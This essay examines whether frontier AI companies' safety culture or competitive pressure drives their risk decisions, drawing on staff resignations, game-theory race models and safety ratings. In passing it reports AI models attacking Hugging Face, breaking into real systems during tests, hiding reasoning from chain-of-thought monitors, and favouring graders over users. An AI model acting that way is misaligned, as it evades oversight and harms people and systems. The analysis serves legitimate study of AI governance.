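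In *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, Luan, Zhao and colleagues pooled 67 sets of results covering 20,957 people. Among the factors they linked to the behaviour were organisational identification and moral disengagement, or persuading oneself that ordinary moral standards do not apply to a particular act. With so much data, the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke of one workplace, but a correlation does not establish the cause. Identifying with a company might lead people to bend rules for it, or bending rules for it might lead them to identify with it more. Surveys of this kind also tend to depend on what employees are willing to admit.

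*The Dark Side of Organizational Identification* draws on earlier work for a theory close to Zarkesh's point about self-image. The theory holds that people who identify strongly with an organisation experience a threat to it as a threat to themselves, and excuse misconduct as necessary to protect a shared self-image. These motives are harder to measure than the behaviour they are meant to explain.

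How people feel after misconduct meant to help their organization may affect whether they repeat it. *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (Zou, Wang and Liu, 2025) combined 34 studies with 83,810 participants. Pride made further misconduct easier to justify, though it also encouraged some good conduct. Guilt and shame moved people to make amends. If this carries over to AI companies, staff who feel proud of pressing ahead for humanity's sake would be slower to correct a mistake than staff who feel uneasy about doing so.

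All this research concerns acts that most people would recognise as wrong, such as deceiving a customer. A manager who decides that two more weeks of testing are not worth losing the lead has not deceived anyone. The findings are therefore a better guide to whether a devoted employee would hide a bad test result than to whether the same employee would misjudge a risk in good faith, which is Zarkesh's main concern.

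Bingham, quoted by BYU News, cited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, as an example of a "high-mission, strong-values organization". The example shows that a company can have fine values and still commit serious wrongdoing. But people remember Enron because it collapsed, and one famous failure can't show whether companies with a strong mission go wrong more often than others.

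*Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found that people who identify more with their organisation speak up more at work. The attachment that tempts someone to protect a company can also make them care enough to point out its faults. The same Anthropic researcher might object loudly to a badly designed test and never ask whether the company should be racing to build the model at all.

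### Testing the argument

People who leave a company also have beliefs to protect. In the three months after he quit, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists who cover the industry. His views changed as a result, which he takes as a sign of how much he had missed at Anthropic. He may be right, but new acquaintances shape opinions just as old colleagues do, and someone who has resigned has a reason to want to believe it was the right decision. If guilt moves people to make amends, it could also lead a former employee to judge the old company too harshly.

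In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well they predict text they have not seen. AI companies usually guard these figures closely, and Zarkesh called the disclosure "a true olive branch". He also acknowledged that OpenAI may expect to gain if the industry adopts rules based on that measure. A suspicious reader at Anthropic would give that possible gain more weight than Zarkesh does, and the disclosure alone does not show which of them is biased.

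Anthropic's staff may have personal reasons to believe that their rivals are careless, but that belief could still be true. Some evidence supports it. For example, Anthropic ranked first when Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks, although its score was low.

The incidents distinguish the companies less clearly. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic announced a break-out by its models within about a week of OpenAI's announcement in the summer of 2026. Free Press Journal reported that, in the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its Claude models breaking into real systems during cybersecurity tests. These counts can't rank the two companies, since they depend on how hard each one looked and how much it published. But the argument for staying ahead justifies a high bar only if there is a large difference between Anthropic and its rivals, and the incidents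 give little support for such a difference.

Zarkesh's argument also risks becoming impossible to refute, because a critic could treat every decision to press on as bias and every decision to hold back as an exception. Zarkesh partly avoids this by giving Anthropic credit for acts that involved some sacrifice. He mentions that it brought in external evaluators, delayed its next major pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. He also credits it with publishing valuable alignment research, setting precedents for transparency and working with politicians on regulation. These acts show that Anthropic can adopt a safety measure even when it slows the company down.

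Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Business Insider. Some people at Anthropic had answered Coxon in September. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best". Zarkesh would probably accept that, since his complaint is about what trying hard can lead to.

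A better test would look at how people at Anthropic respond to good news about a rival. If they are reasoning soundly, evidence that OpenAI has become more careful should make them more willing to accept a delay, whereas people protecting a belief would find reasons to dismiss it. EconoTimes reported one possible example of such a dismissal, in which Zarkesh criticised Amodei for what Zarkesh considered a dismissive reference to an important OpenAI safety disclosure. One remark, judged by a critic, is weak evidence. If the disclosure was the one about pretraining loss, Amodei also had a fair reason to be unimpressed, because Zarkesh himself calls that measure a very rough indicator of the harm a model can cause.

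Zarkesh expects this problem to keep coming back. If AI companies try to agree on a joint slowdown, any scheme they consider will have real flaws and will suit some of them better than others, so Anthropic will always be able to find a reasonable argument against it. He doubts that even Anthropic will be able to tell whether it is rejecting a scheme for its flaws or for its effect on the lead.

Before the next proposal or test result arrives, staff could guard against this by writing down what evidence would change their minds about a rival. It is easier to set a standard honestly before anyone knows which decision it will favour. According to Faisal, Zarkesh proposes more contact between the companies, beginning with direct talks between Amodei and Altman. Talks might soften opinions without making them more accurate, since two leaders can come to trust each other and both be wrong. An external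 evaluator with access to several companies could compare how they handle a worrying result, which an employee of one company cannot do.

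## The view that committed staff at the frontier make safety work better

Zarkesh left Anthropic partly because he was no longer confident that its existence made the world better off. Amodei, its chief executive, is still confident that it does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that a careful company can therefore make the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be.

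OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tells a similar story about his career. Before he co-founded OpenAI, he ran a weekly reading group on AI safety at the payments company Stripe. He decided the best thing he could do was help AI go "slightly better than it would without me", as he put it in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

Good motives do not guarantee good safety work, so the companies' case depends on what committed people can do only at the frontier. Its supporters say these people can study problems that weaker models do not have and influence a model while the company is still building it. They also say that a leading company can set standards for its rivals, and that staff who fear the technology will press for costly precautions.

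### Problems that weaker models do not have

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI reads these steps for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls this monitoring OpenAI's main bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. The monitoring depends on not rewarding or penalising the chain of thought itself during training. A model rewarded only for its results has no direct incentive to conceal a bad plan when it reasons, but it might learn to do so if OpenAI also penalised bad thoughts.

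OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra models indicate that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Pachocki attributes this to several changes in the models. Their reasoning increasingly blends with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any reasoning down. A researcher with access only to the models of 2024 could not have measured this decline, though they might have predicted it.

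The finding is a good reason to give safety researchers access to the strongest models. It is weaker evidence that this access makes the models safer, because the researchers are encountering new problems while their best tool is getting worse. Pachocki is hopeful about fixes, such as monitors that read a model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning, but OpenAI is still working on them.

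Progress in alignment has been uneven too. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but within weeks OpenAI scrapped Astra's planned successor over concerns about its honesty.

### Pachocki on stronger models and maximum speed

Pachocki believes that stronger models will help with safety, but also that companies cannot keep developing them at full speed for much longer, so each side of the argument can cite part of his essay.

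He begins his case for stronger models with two examples of safety research advancing together with general capability. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers was essential to the first AI assistants, and monitoring the chain of thought became possible only with reasoning models. He also doubts that, without help from more powerful AI, researchers will soon find a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time.

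He adds that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share minimum safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

The two beliefs are compatible if a company trains a stronger model only when it is confident it can monitor that model, and then uses the model to improve the monitoring of the next one. But a model that helps with alignment research also needs monitoring. If staff can't tell whether it is reasoning honestly, they have to check its work by other means, and that gets harder as the work goes beyond what they could have done themselves.

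"For much longer" is also vague, since Pachocki gives no date or measurement for when maximum speed stops being acceptable. Two of his colleagues could agree with him and still disagree about whether to start the next training run.

Meanwhile, OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because Pachocki believes a company can't stay at the frontier otherwise. He stresses that he doesn't think the research community as a whole should greatly speed up. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but he thinks the situation requires broader intervention. So one of the most senior researchers in the field, who takes the danger seriously, does not think committed staff are enough.

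### Influence while a model is being built

When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users. According to Pachocki, it did this mainly to avoid pressure to supervise the reasoning. If users had been able to read every step, OpenAI would have had a reason to train the model to produce steps that looked acceptable. A secondary purpose was to prevent distillation.

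OpenAI's researchers recognised the value of monitoring while developing reasoning models, so they could build the product around it. An outside tester who received the finished model could not have done this, because training would already have shaped the reasoning. This precedent supports Mark Chen's argument that safety staff should have an earlier say.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason to be present early. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that testing a model alone can't reveal many risks, because they depend on the procedures around it, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every use of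 the model.

But OpenAI had its own people in place before that incident. Its responders saw the warning signs in June, early enough to prevent the attack, and misjudged them. Being there early gives safety staff a chance to act, but whether they take it depends on their judgement and on how much they think a false alarm would hurt them.

### The race to the top

Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that when one company shows a responsible practice is workable, market pressure pushes its rivals to adopt it. He says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

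Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a practice it was known for. When they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The commitments on outside evaluators are a recent test of the idea. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", roughly what a member of staff can see. Sam Altman responded within days by pledging the same for OpenAI, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. No law required either pledge. In November *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with four organisations, but the access was narrower than Altman had promised.

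Anthropic may not have caused even that part. OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent evaluators. OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face attack. Dubach makes the same point about safety frameworks in *Two Anthropics*. Several companies have adopted similar frameworks, but this does not prove that Anthropic raised its rivals' standards, because shared regulatory pressure could also have produced the similarity.

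Another doubt is whether the recruits' messages are sincere. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that candidates might praise a practice to seem a good cultural fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. The effect might still be good, since a rival misled in this way could adopt a useful precaution.

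Amodei accepts that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but it also speeds up the field. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how good the leader's standards are. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the company encourages its rivals to build superintelligence sooner in exchange for precautions that would not be enough.

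### Amodei's exchange with Calvin

In October 2026 Amodei defended this strategy in a reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Anthropic had faced a backlash over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill, and Calvin wrote on October 19 that its response did not address the central issue. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei answered two days later with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. For example, Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos models by four months while it strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks.

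Calvin had made a list of nine criticisms. The table groups them with Amodei's answers, as Mowshowitz summarised them.

| What Calvin criticised | How Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team, $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks | This is ordinary business and predates his call to slow the frontier |
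| Dropping the unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and writing a weaker "compliance framework" alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that played down hacking by Claude, the comment "you can't do safety from second place", and the leaked bill, which would have overridden much state law | Anthropic could have handled these better |

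Amodei said that the sacrifices on his list far outweighed Calvin's criticisms. The two lists are hard to compare because they concern different questions. The delay to Mythos shows that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. The computing deals bear on whether it is helping to speed up the field, which Amodei himself counts as a drawback of being ahead. The compliance framework raises a different problem for his theory. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write one, and rivals that copy a leader's good practices can also copy its weaker ones.

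Amodei's list also does not show that committed staff brought about these decisions. A chief executive could have made them alone, and Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of staff influence, since it came after researchers raised concerns.

Evan Hubinger's case counts against the argument. He still leads alignment science at Anthropic, but in September he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Yet Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that each new version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief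 denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reported. Senior safety staff can be alarmed, say so publicly and keep their jobs while the company continues to speed up its own research.

Anthropic's usual answer is that slowing down would let less careful developers catch up. The columnist Parmy Olson objects that under this logic "nothing could make it stop" (*Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*). Olson wrote this before Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, which shows that the company will at least delay releases in some circumstances. Amodei says Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has not explained how he would find that out. Without a stated test, staff who think Anthropic has reached that point have no standard to hold their leaders to.

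### Being near the front and being first

Safety researchers may need frontier models without needing their employer to lead the race. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If a new fault appears only above a certain level of capability, safety researchers at the second company will encounter it about three months later. They can still study it then, and the first company may already have warned them.

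A lead gives a company time. The company in front could delay a model by three months without falling behind, whereas its rival would fall further back. But a lead makes the world safer in this way only if the company is willing to use it up. Amodei said that the Mythos delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic could accept that because it did not treat staying ahead as an absolute requirement.

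The other arguments also apply to companies that aren't in first place. Any company that trains its own models can put safety staff inside development, and any company with a product to sell can give up revenue for a precaution. Amodei writes in a footnote that even the race to the top "still works to some extent" for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully. This claim is more modest than the comment about second place that Calvin criticised.

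The case for staying close to the front is stronger. Pachocki writes that significant advances in AI methods tend to go with access to computing power, and OpenAI sought much more of it than it had planned because it saw no other way to remain at the frontier. A company that fell years behind might lose the money and chips it needs to build the models its safety researchers want to study. But that risk doesn't justify refusing a two-week check because a rival might launch first.

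### Whether outside researchers could do the same work

Some of the research that seems to require a job at a frontier company has involved outsiders. Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to study how its models change during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that as this training continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader scoring them seems to want over what users ask for. The researchers needed versions of a model from different points in its training, but they did not all need to work for OpenAI.

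Safety work is much worse when the people doing it have too little access. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated OpenAI with a researcher from another nonprofit. They had six days on site in total, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An employee could have spent weeks on the same records and asked colleagues to explain them.

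Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to employment. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public.

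Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI selects the employees the team may speak to and can withhold information for reasons such as security or trade secrets. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule matters most for questions about culture, since an employee with a complaint about managers may not want those managers to know about the conversation.

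Outside evaluators also have advantages over staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Outside evaluators also have less need than the company's staff to believe that its lead protects the world, the belief that worried Zarkesh. OpenAI says its assessors may "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, both companies choose their own evaluators, so a group that hopes to be chosen again has a reason to soften its criticism.

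So with enough access, outside researchers could probably do much of the work of finding and measuring faults. They are less able to replace the people who design a model. An evaluator could have recommended that OpenAI leave the chain of thought unsupervised, but only OpenAI could decide to train the model that way. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, will help to debug models during training, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire may therefore be able to influence a model early, but it will find it harder to judge that model independently after helping to fix it.

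## The view that competition and money matter more than culture

Joe Benton managed a team at Anthropic that worked on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may become more capable than the people checking them. He left in late August 2026 to join the outside evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. "This is not about one particular company," he added. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

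On this view, a company's culture is a product of competition and the need for money. Confident people at OpenAI and frightened people at Anthropic move in the same direction because they face the same rivals and need money from similar investors. If a company replaced its whole staff, the new employees would soon make the same choices.

Benton says many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building. They feel trapped because they may be contributing to enormous harm, but less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. Zarkesh suspects that such people are too ready to distrust their rivals. Benton does not suggest that his colleagues have misjudged their dilemma.

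His remedies would change a company's incentives but not its habits. He wants companies to disclose how fast capabilities are improving, report near misses, meet minimum standards and submit to independent assessment. In a post on X, quoted in The Tribune's *Another AI Researcher quits, claims companies racing to build machines* (2026), he hoped that such checks would move companies' incentives "away from racing". He also thinks that just keeping progress at its current pace could be a win, but that companies would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed to restrain themselves together.

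Benton knew Anthropic's safety work from the inside, but his claim covers every frontier company, and he gives no figures for any of them. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A low share doesn't necessarily mean little safety work, because some of that work needs few chips. To show that competition keeps the share low, one would also need to know what it would be if Anthropic had no rivals.

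### Hitzig on rules and revenue

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there helping shape how the company built and priced its models. Her New York Times essay was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

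Hitzig does not think advertising is wrong in itself. OpenAI had promised to label the ads, place them below ChatGPT's answers and keep them from influencing those answers. She expected the first ads to comply but worried about later versions, because advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules" (as reprinted by DT Next). Facebook had once promised its users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, but it later abolished the votes. Hitzig blames Facebook's gradual retreat from its promises on a business that rewarded engagement above all else.

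A company can break a promise without anyone deciding to, because normalization of deviance can make one profitable exception after another seem acceptable. Hitzig thinks this may already have begun at OpenAI. The company's principles forbid it to maximise engagement solely for advertising revenue, but she cites reports that it already tries to increase the number of daily users, probably by making ChatGPT more flattering. The word "solely" makes the rule easy to get around, since a company can nearly always name a second reason for wanting more users.

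Her essay is about the manipulation of users, a very different risk from loss of control. But a safety framework has the same weakness as an advertising policy, because the company that wrote it can also rewrite it. Her proposed remedies include a surcharge on business customers to pay for free access, and a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding authority over how OpenAI uses people's conversations for advertising.

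Hitzig also separates money from competition. Anthropic says it will never run ads, and she attributes this to its completely different revenue strategy and much smaller number of users. Two competing companies can therefore face different temptations, depending on who pays them.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to show how a race can become dangerous even if every team in it weighs the risks rationally. Their model has five variables:

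- **n** is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- **c** is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- **µ** sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is low, a team gains a lot by skimping on safety.
- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- **e** is enmity, or hostility between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

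The team with the highest capability minus safety level, c − s, wins. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.8, and another has 0.6 and 0.3. The less capable team wins by 0.3 to 0.1. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, so this race has a 70% chance of ending in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is how much more it values its own success than a rival's.

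The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. Lower safety also adds risk in the races the team would have won anyway, which are 1 in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams or their hostility rises. If µ/(en) exceeds 1, teams choose total safety.

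The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ = 1. At that value, dropping every precaution gives as large an advantage as the widest possible gap in capability.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
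| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its capability lead over the second team divided by e. Safety is therefore very low when the race is close.

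At full hostility, private knowledge is never more dangerous than shared knowledge, but at lower hostility it can be, as the table shows. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when knowledge is private. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

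The result about information complicates Benton's proposal that companies publish more about their progress, because rivals in the model who read those figures would have more reason to cut safety. But the model contains no government or evaluator that could use the same figures to slow the race. Companies could also give the figures to an evaluator in confidence instead of publishing them. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

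The model differs greatly from the present industry. It has one race with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. The model also assumes that teams respond to incentives, so it can't show that incentives drive OpenAI or Anthropic. And hostility depends partly on how people at one company feel about another, so culture can matter even in a model of pure competition.

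### How a belief can change the outcome

In the model's equilibrium, each team correctly predicts how much care the others will take, but real companies can be wrong about this. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

A company wants only to avoid a disaster, and it can go carefully or fast. If it goes carefully, it has a 40% chance of winning, and its win would be safe with probability 95%. If it goes fast, it has a 60% chance of winning, and its win would be safe with probability 85%. Otherwise its rival wins, and r is the probability that the rival's win is safe. The chance of a safe outcome is then:

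- Careful: 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × r = 0.38 + 0.60r
- Fast: 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × r = 0.51 + 0.40r

Care is the better choice only if r is above 65%. Suppose r is actually 90%, but staff believe it is 60%. They go fast because they estimate that doing so reduces the chance of disaster from 26% to 25%, when it actually raises the chance from 8% to 13%. They meant to make the world safer, and their only mistake was their estimate of their rival.

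This mistake does harm only because going carefully lowers the company's chance of winning so much. If going carefully gave the company a 50% chance of winning instead of 40%, it would be the better choice whenever r was above 35%. The same staff would then go carefully despite their low opinion of the rival.

Accurate beliefs are not always enough to slow a company down either. Suppose staff know that r is 90%, but investors or pride lead the company to care who wins. If it values a rival's safe win at less than about 72% of its own, it will still go fast.

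In this example, competition sets the payoffs, and culture shapes what staff believe about the rival. The extra 5 points of risk require both, so they can't sensibly be divided between the two. Fixing either would prevent the harm here. Regulators could reduce what a company loses by being cautious, for instance by holding every company to the same testing period, or the two companies could give each other better evidence of how careful they are.

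### What investors can demand

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026 shows in unusual detail the financial pressure on a frontier company. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Spread evenly, that is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that rate.

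Most of this revenue depends on how much customers use the models, while many of the costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explained. Anthropic must therefore keep paying for its chips while a model waits for safety checks. A short delay would not endanger the company, because it had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover the cloud contracts for about two years if the payments were spread evenly. The pressure comes from needing revenue to keep growing for years.

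Anthropic's investors can't simply vote for faster launches. Ordinary shareholders have no voice in how the company is run, according to the L.A. Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz writes that a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of votes on normal matters, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Earlier arrangements gave investors more power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

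But investors can have influence without votes. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has agreed to buy, and a company that has to raise money again must keep investors interested. He also thinks Anthropic is telling investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors "to fund a race" while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

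Anthropic also warned that competitive pressure, the loss of senior staff or very fast growth could draw it away from its mission and so damage its culture, according to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report by newmoney. The warning shows that Anthropic's leaders take seriously the idea that competition can change a culture, but it is not evidence that the damage has happened, because companies write such warnings to cover anything that might go wrong.

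Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has so far held back from listing. It filed confidentially in June 2026, but Altman later signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If shareholders were the main source of haste, Anthropic should now become less cautious than OpenAI. The first sign suggests the opposite, since Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in the same month as its listing. But it is too early to conclude much from this, and Anthropic's founders hold most of the votes, so it is a poor guide to how an ordinary listed company would behave.

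### Companies that face the same rivals

If competition explained everything, competing companies would take similar care over safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, offers a rough comparison in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, with A+ worth 4.3 points and F worth none.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, 2026 | Governance, 2026 |
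|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | not rated | F (0.33) | F | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI compete in the same country for the same researchers and chips, but Anthropic's score is four times xAI's. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. A shortage of money doesn't explain the ranking either. Google and Meta can pay for AI with income from their other businesses, yet both score below Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend much more on outside investors.

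The race also intensified for both Meta and xAI, but their rankings moved in opposite directions. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, but the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the listing is unlikely to explain the fall.

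The same ratings contain the best evidence for Benton's side. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The four companies took the same step despite having different leaders and reputations. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", which suggests that some of the others may have copied it, and such copying is itself an effect of competition.

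These results are consistent if culture affects how careful a company is compared with its rivals, while competition affects whether the whole group becomes more or less careful. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed the poor grades in the winter edition on a lack of regulation. Regulation would apply to every company, so it could make the whole group more careful without removing the differences within it.

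In a study of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, no company scored above 34%, but one that adopted every leading practice already found among its peers would score 54%. Competition can't easily explain why a company lacks a precaution that a direct rival has already adopted. For example, only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, a post that costs very little compared with a data centre. But many written commitments are cheap, and competition may still prevent expensive precautions, such as holding back a finished model for months.

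Neither rating measures culture directly. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information, can't verify what companies tell it, and acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to measure. A secretive company can therefore get a worse grade than a careless one that publishes a lot. xAI returned the institute's questionnaire for earlier editions but not in 2026, so its fall may be partly due to not responding. The Chinese companies also work under different laws, which makes them a poor test of the effect of culture alone.

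### Changes that could separate the causes

Comparing one company before and after a sudden change avoids some of these problems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors with a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman responded by saying OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI's culture can hardly have changed in those few days, so competition is the better explanation for the new schedule. This doesn't show that safety work suffered, because a company can bring forward a release that was already finished.

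A change of leadership or staff while the rivals stay the same would test the opposite explanation, that culture matters more. Meta's reshuffle is the nearest example, but the ratings cover too little of what happened inside the company to show whether the new leaders caused the improvement.

The race model also predicts that when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader will take more care as its lead grows, because it is less likely to be overtaken. If a company spent no longer testing its models with a six-month lead than with a six-week lead, competition alone would not easily explain it, and the company's own habits or ambitions would be the more likely cause.

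Organisations that aren't competing to build frontier AI are also useful for comparison. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, is publicly funded, so shareholders can't be the cause of strain there.

A change in funding would make a good test only if someone had recorded how the company behaved beforehand. Anthropic has already gone public, but OpenAI has not. The evaluators now inside OpenAI could record how long each safety test takes, how often staff ask for a delay and how often they get one. If OpenAI later went public, the same records would show whether anything had changed.

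## Does deadline pressure make safety work worse?

AI companies publish little about how long their staff spend on safety tests, and even less about how tired staff are when they finish. But researchers have studied workload and safety in other industries for decades, and their findings are a better starting point than the testimony of people who resigned from AI companies.

### What other industries have measured

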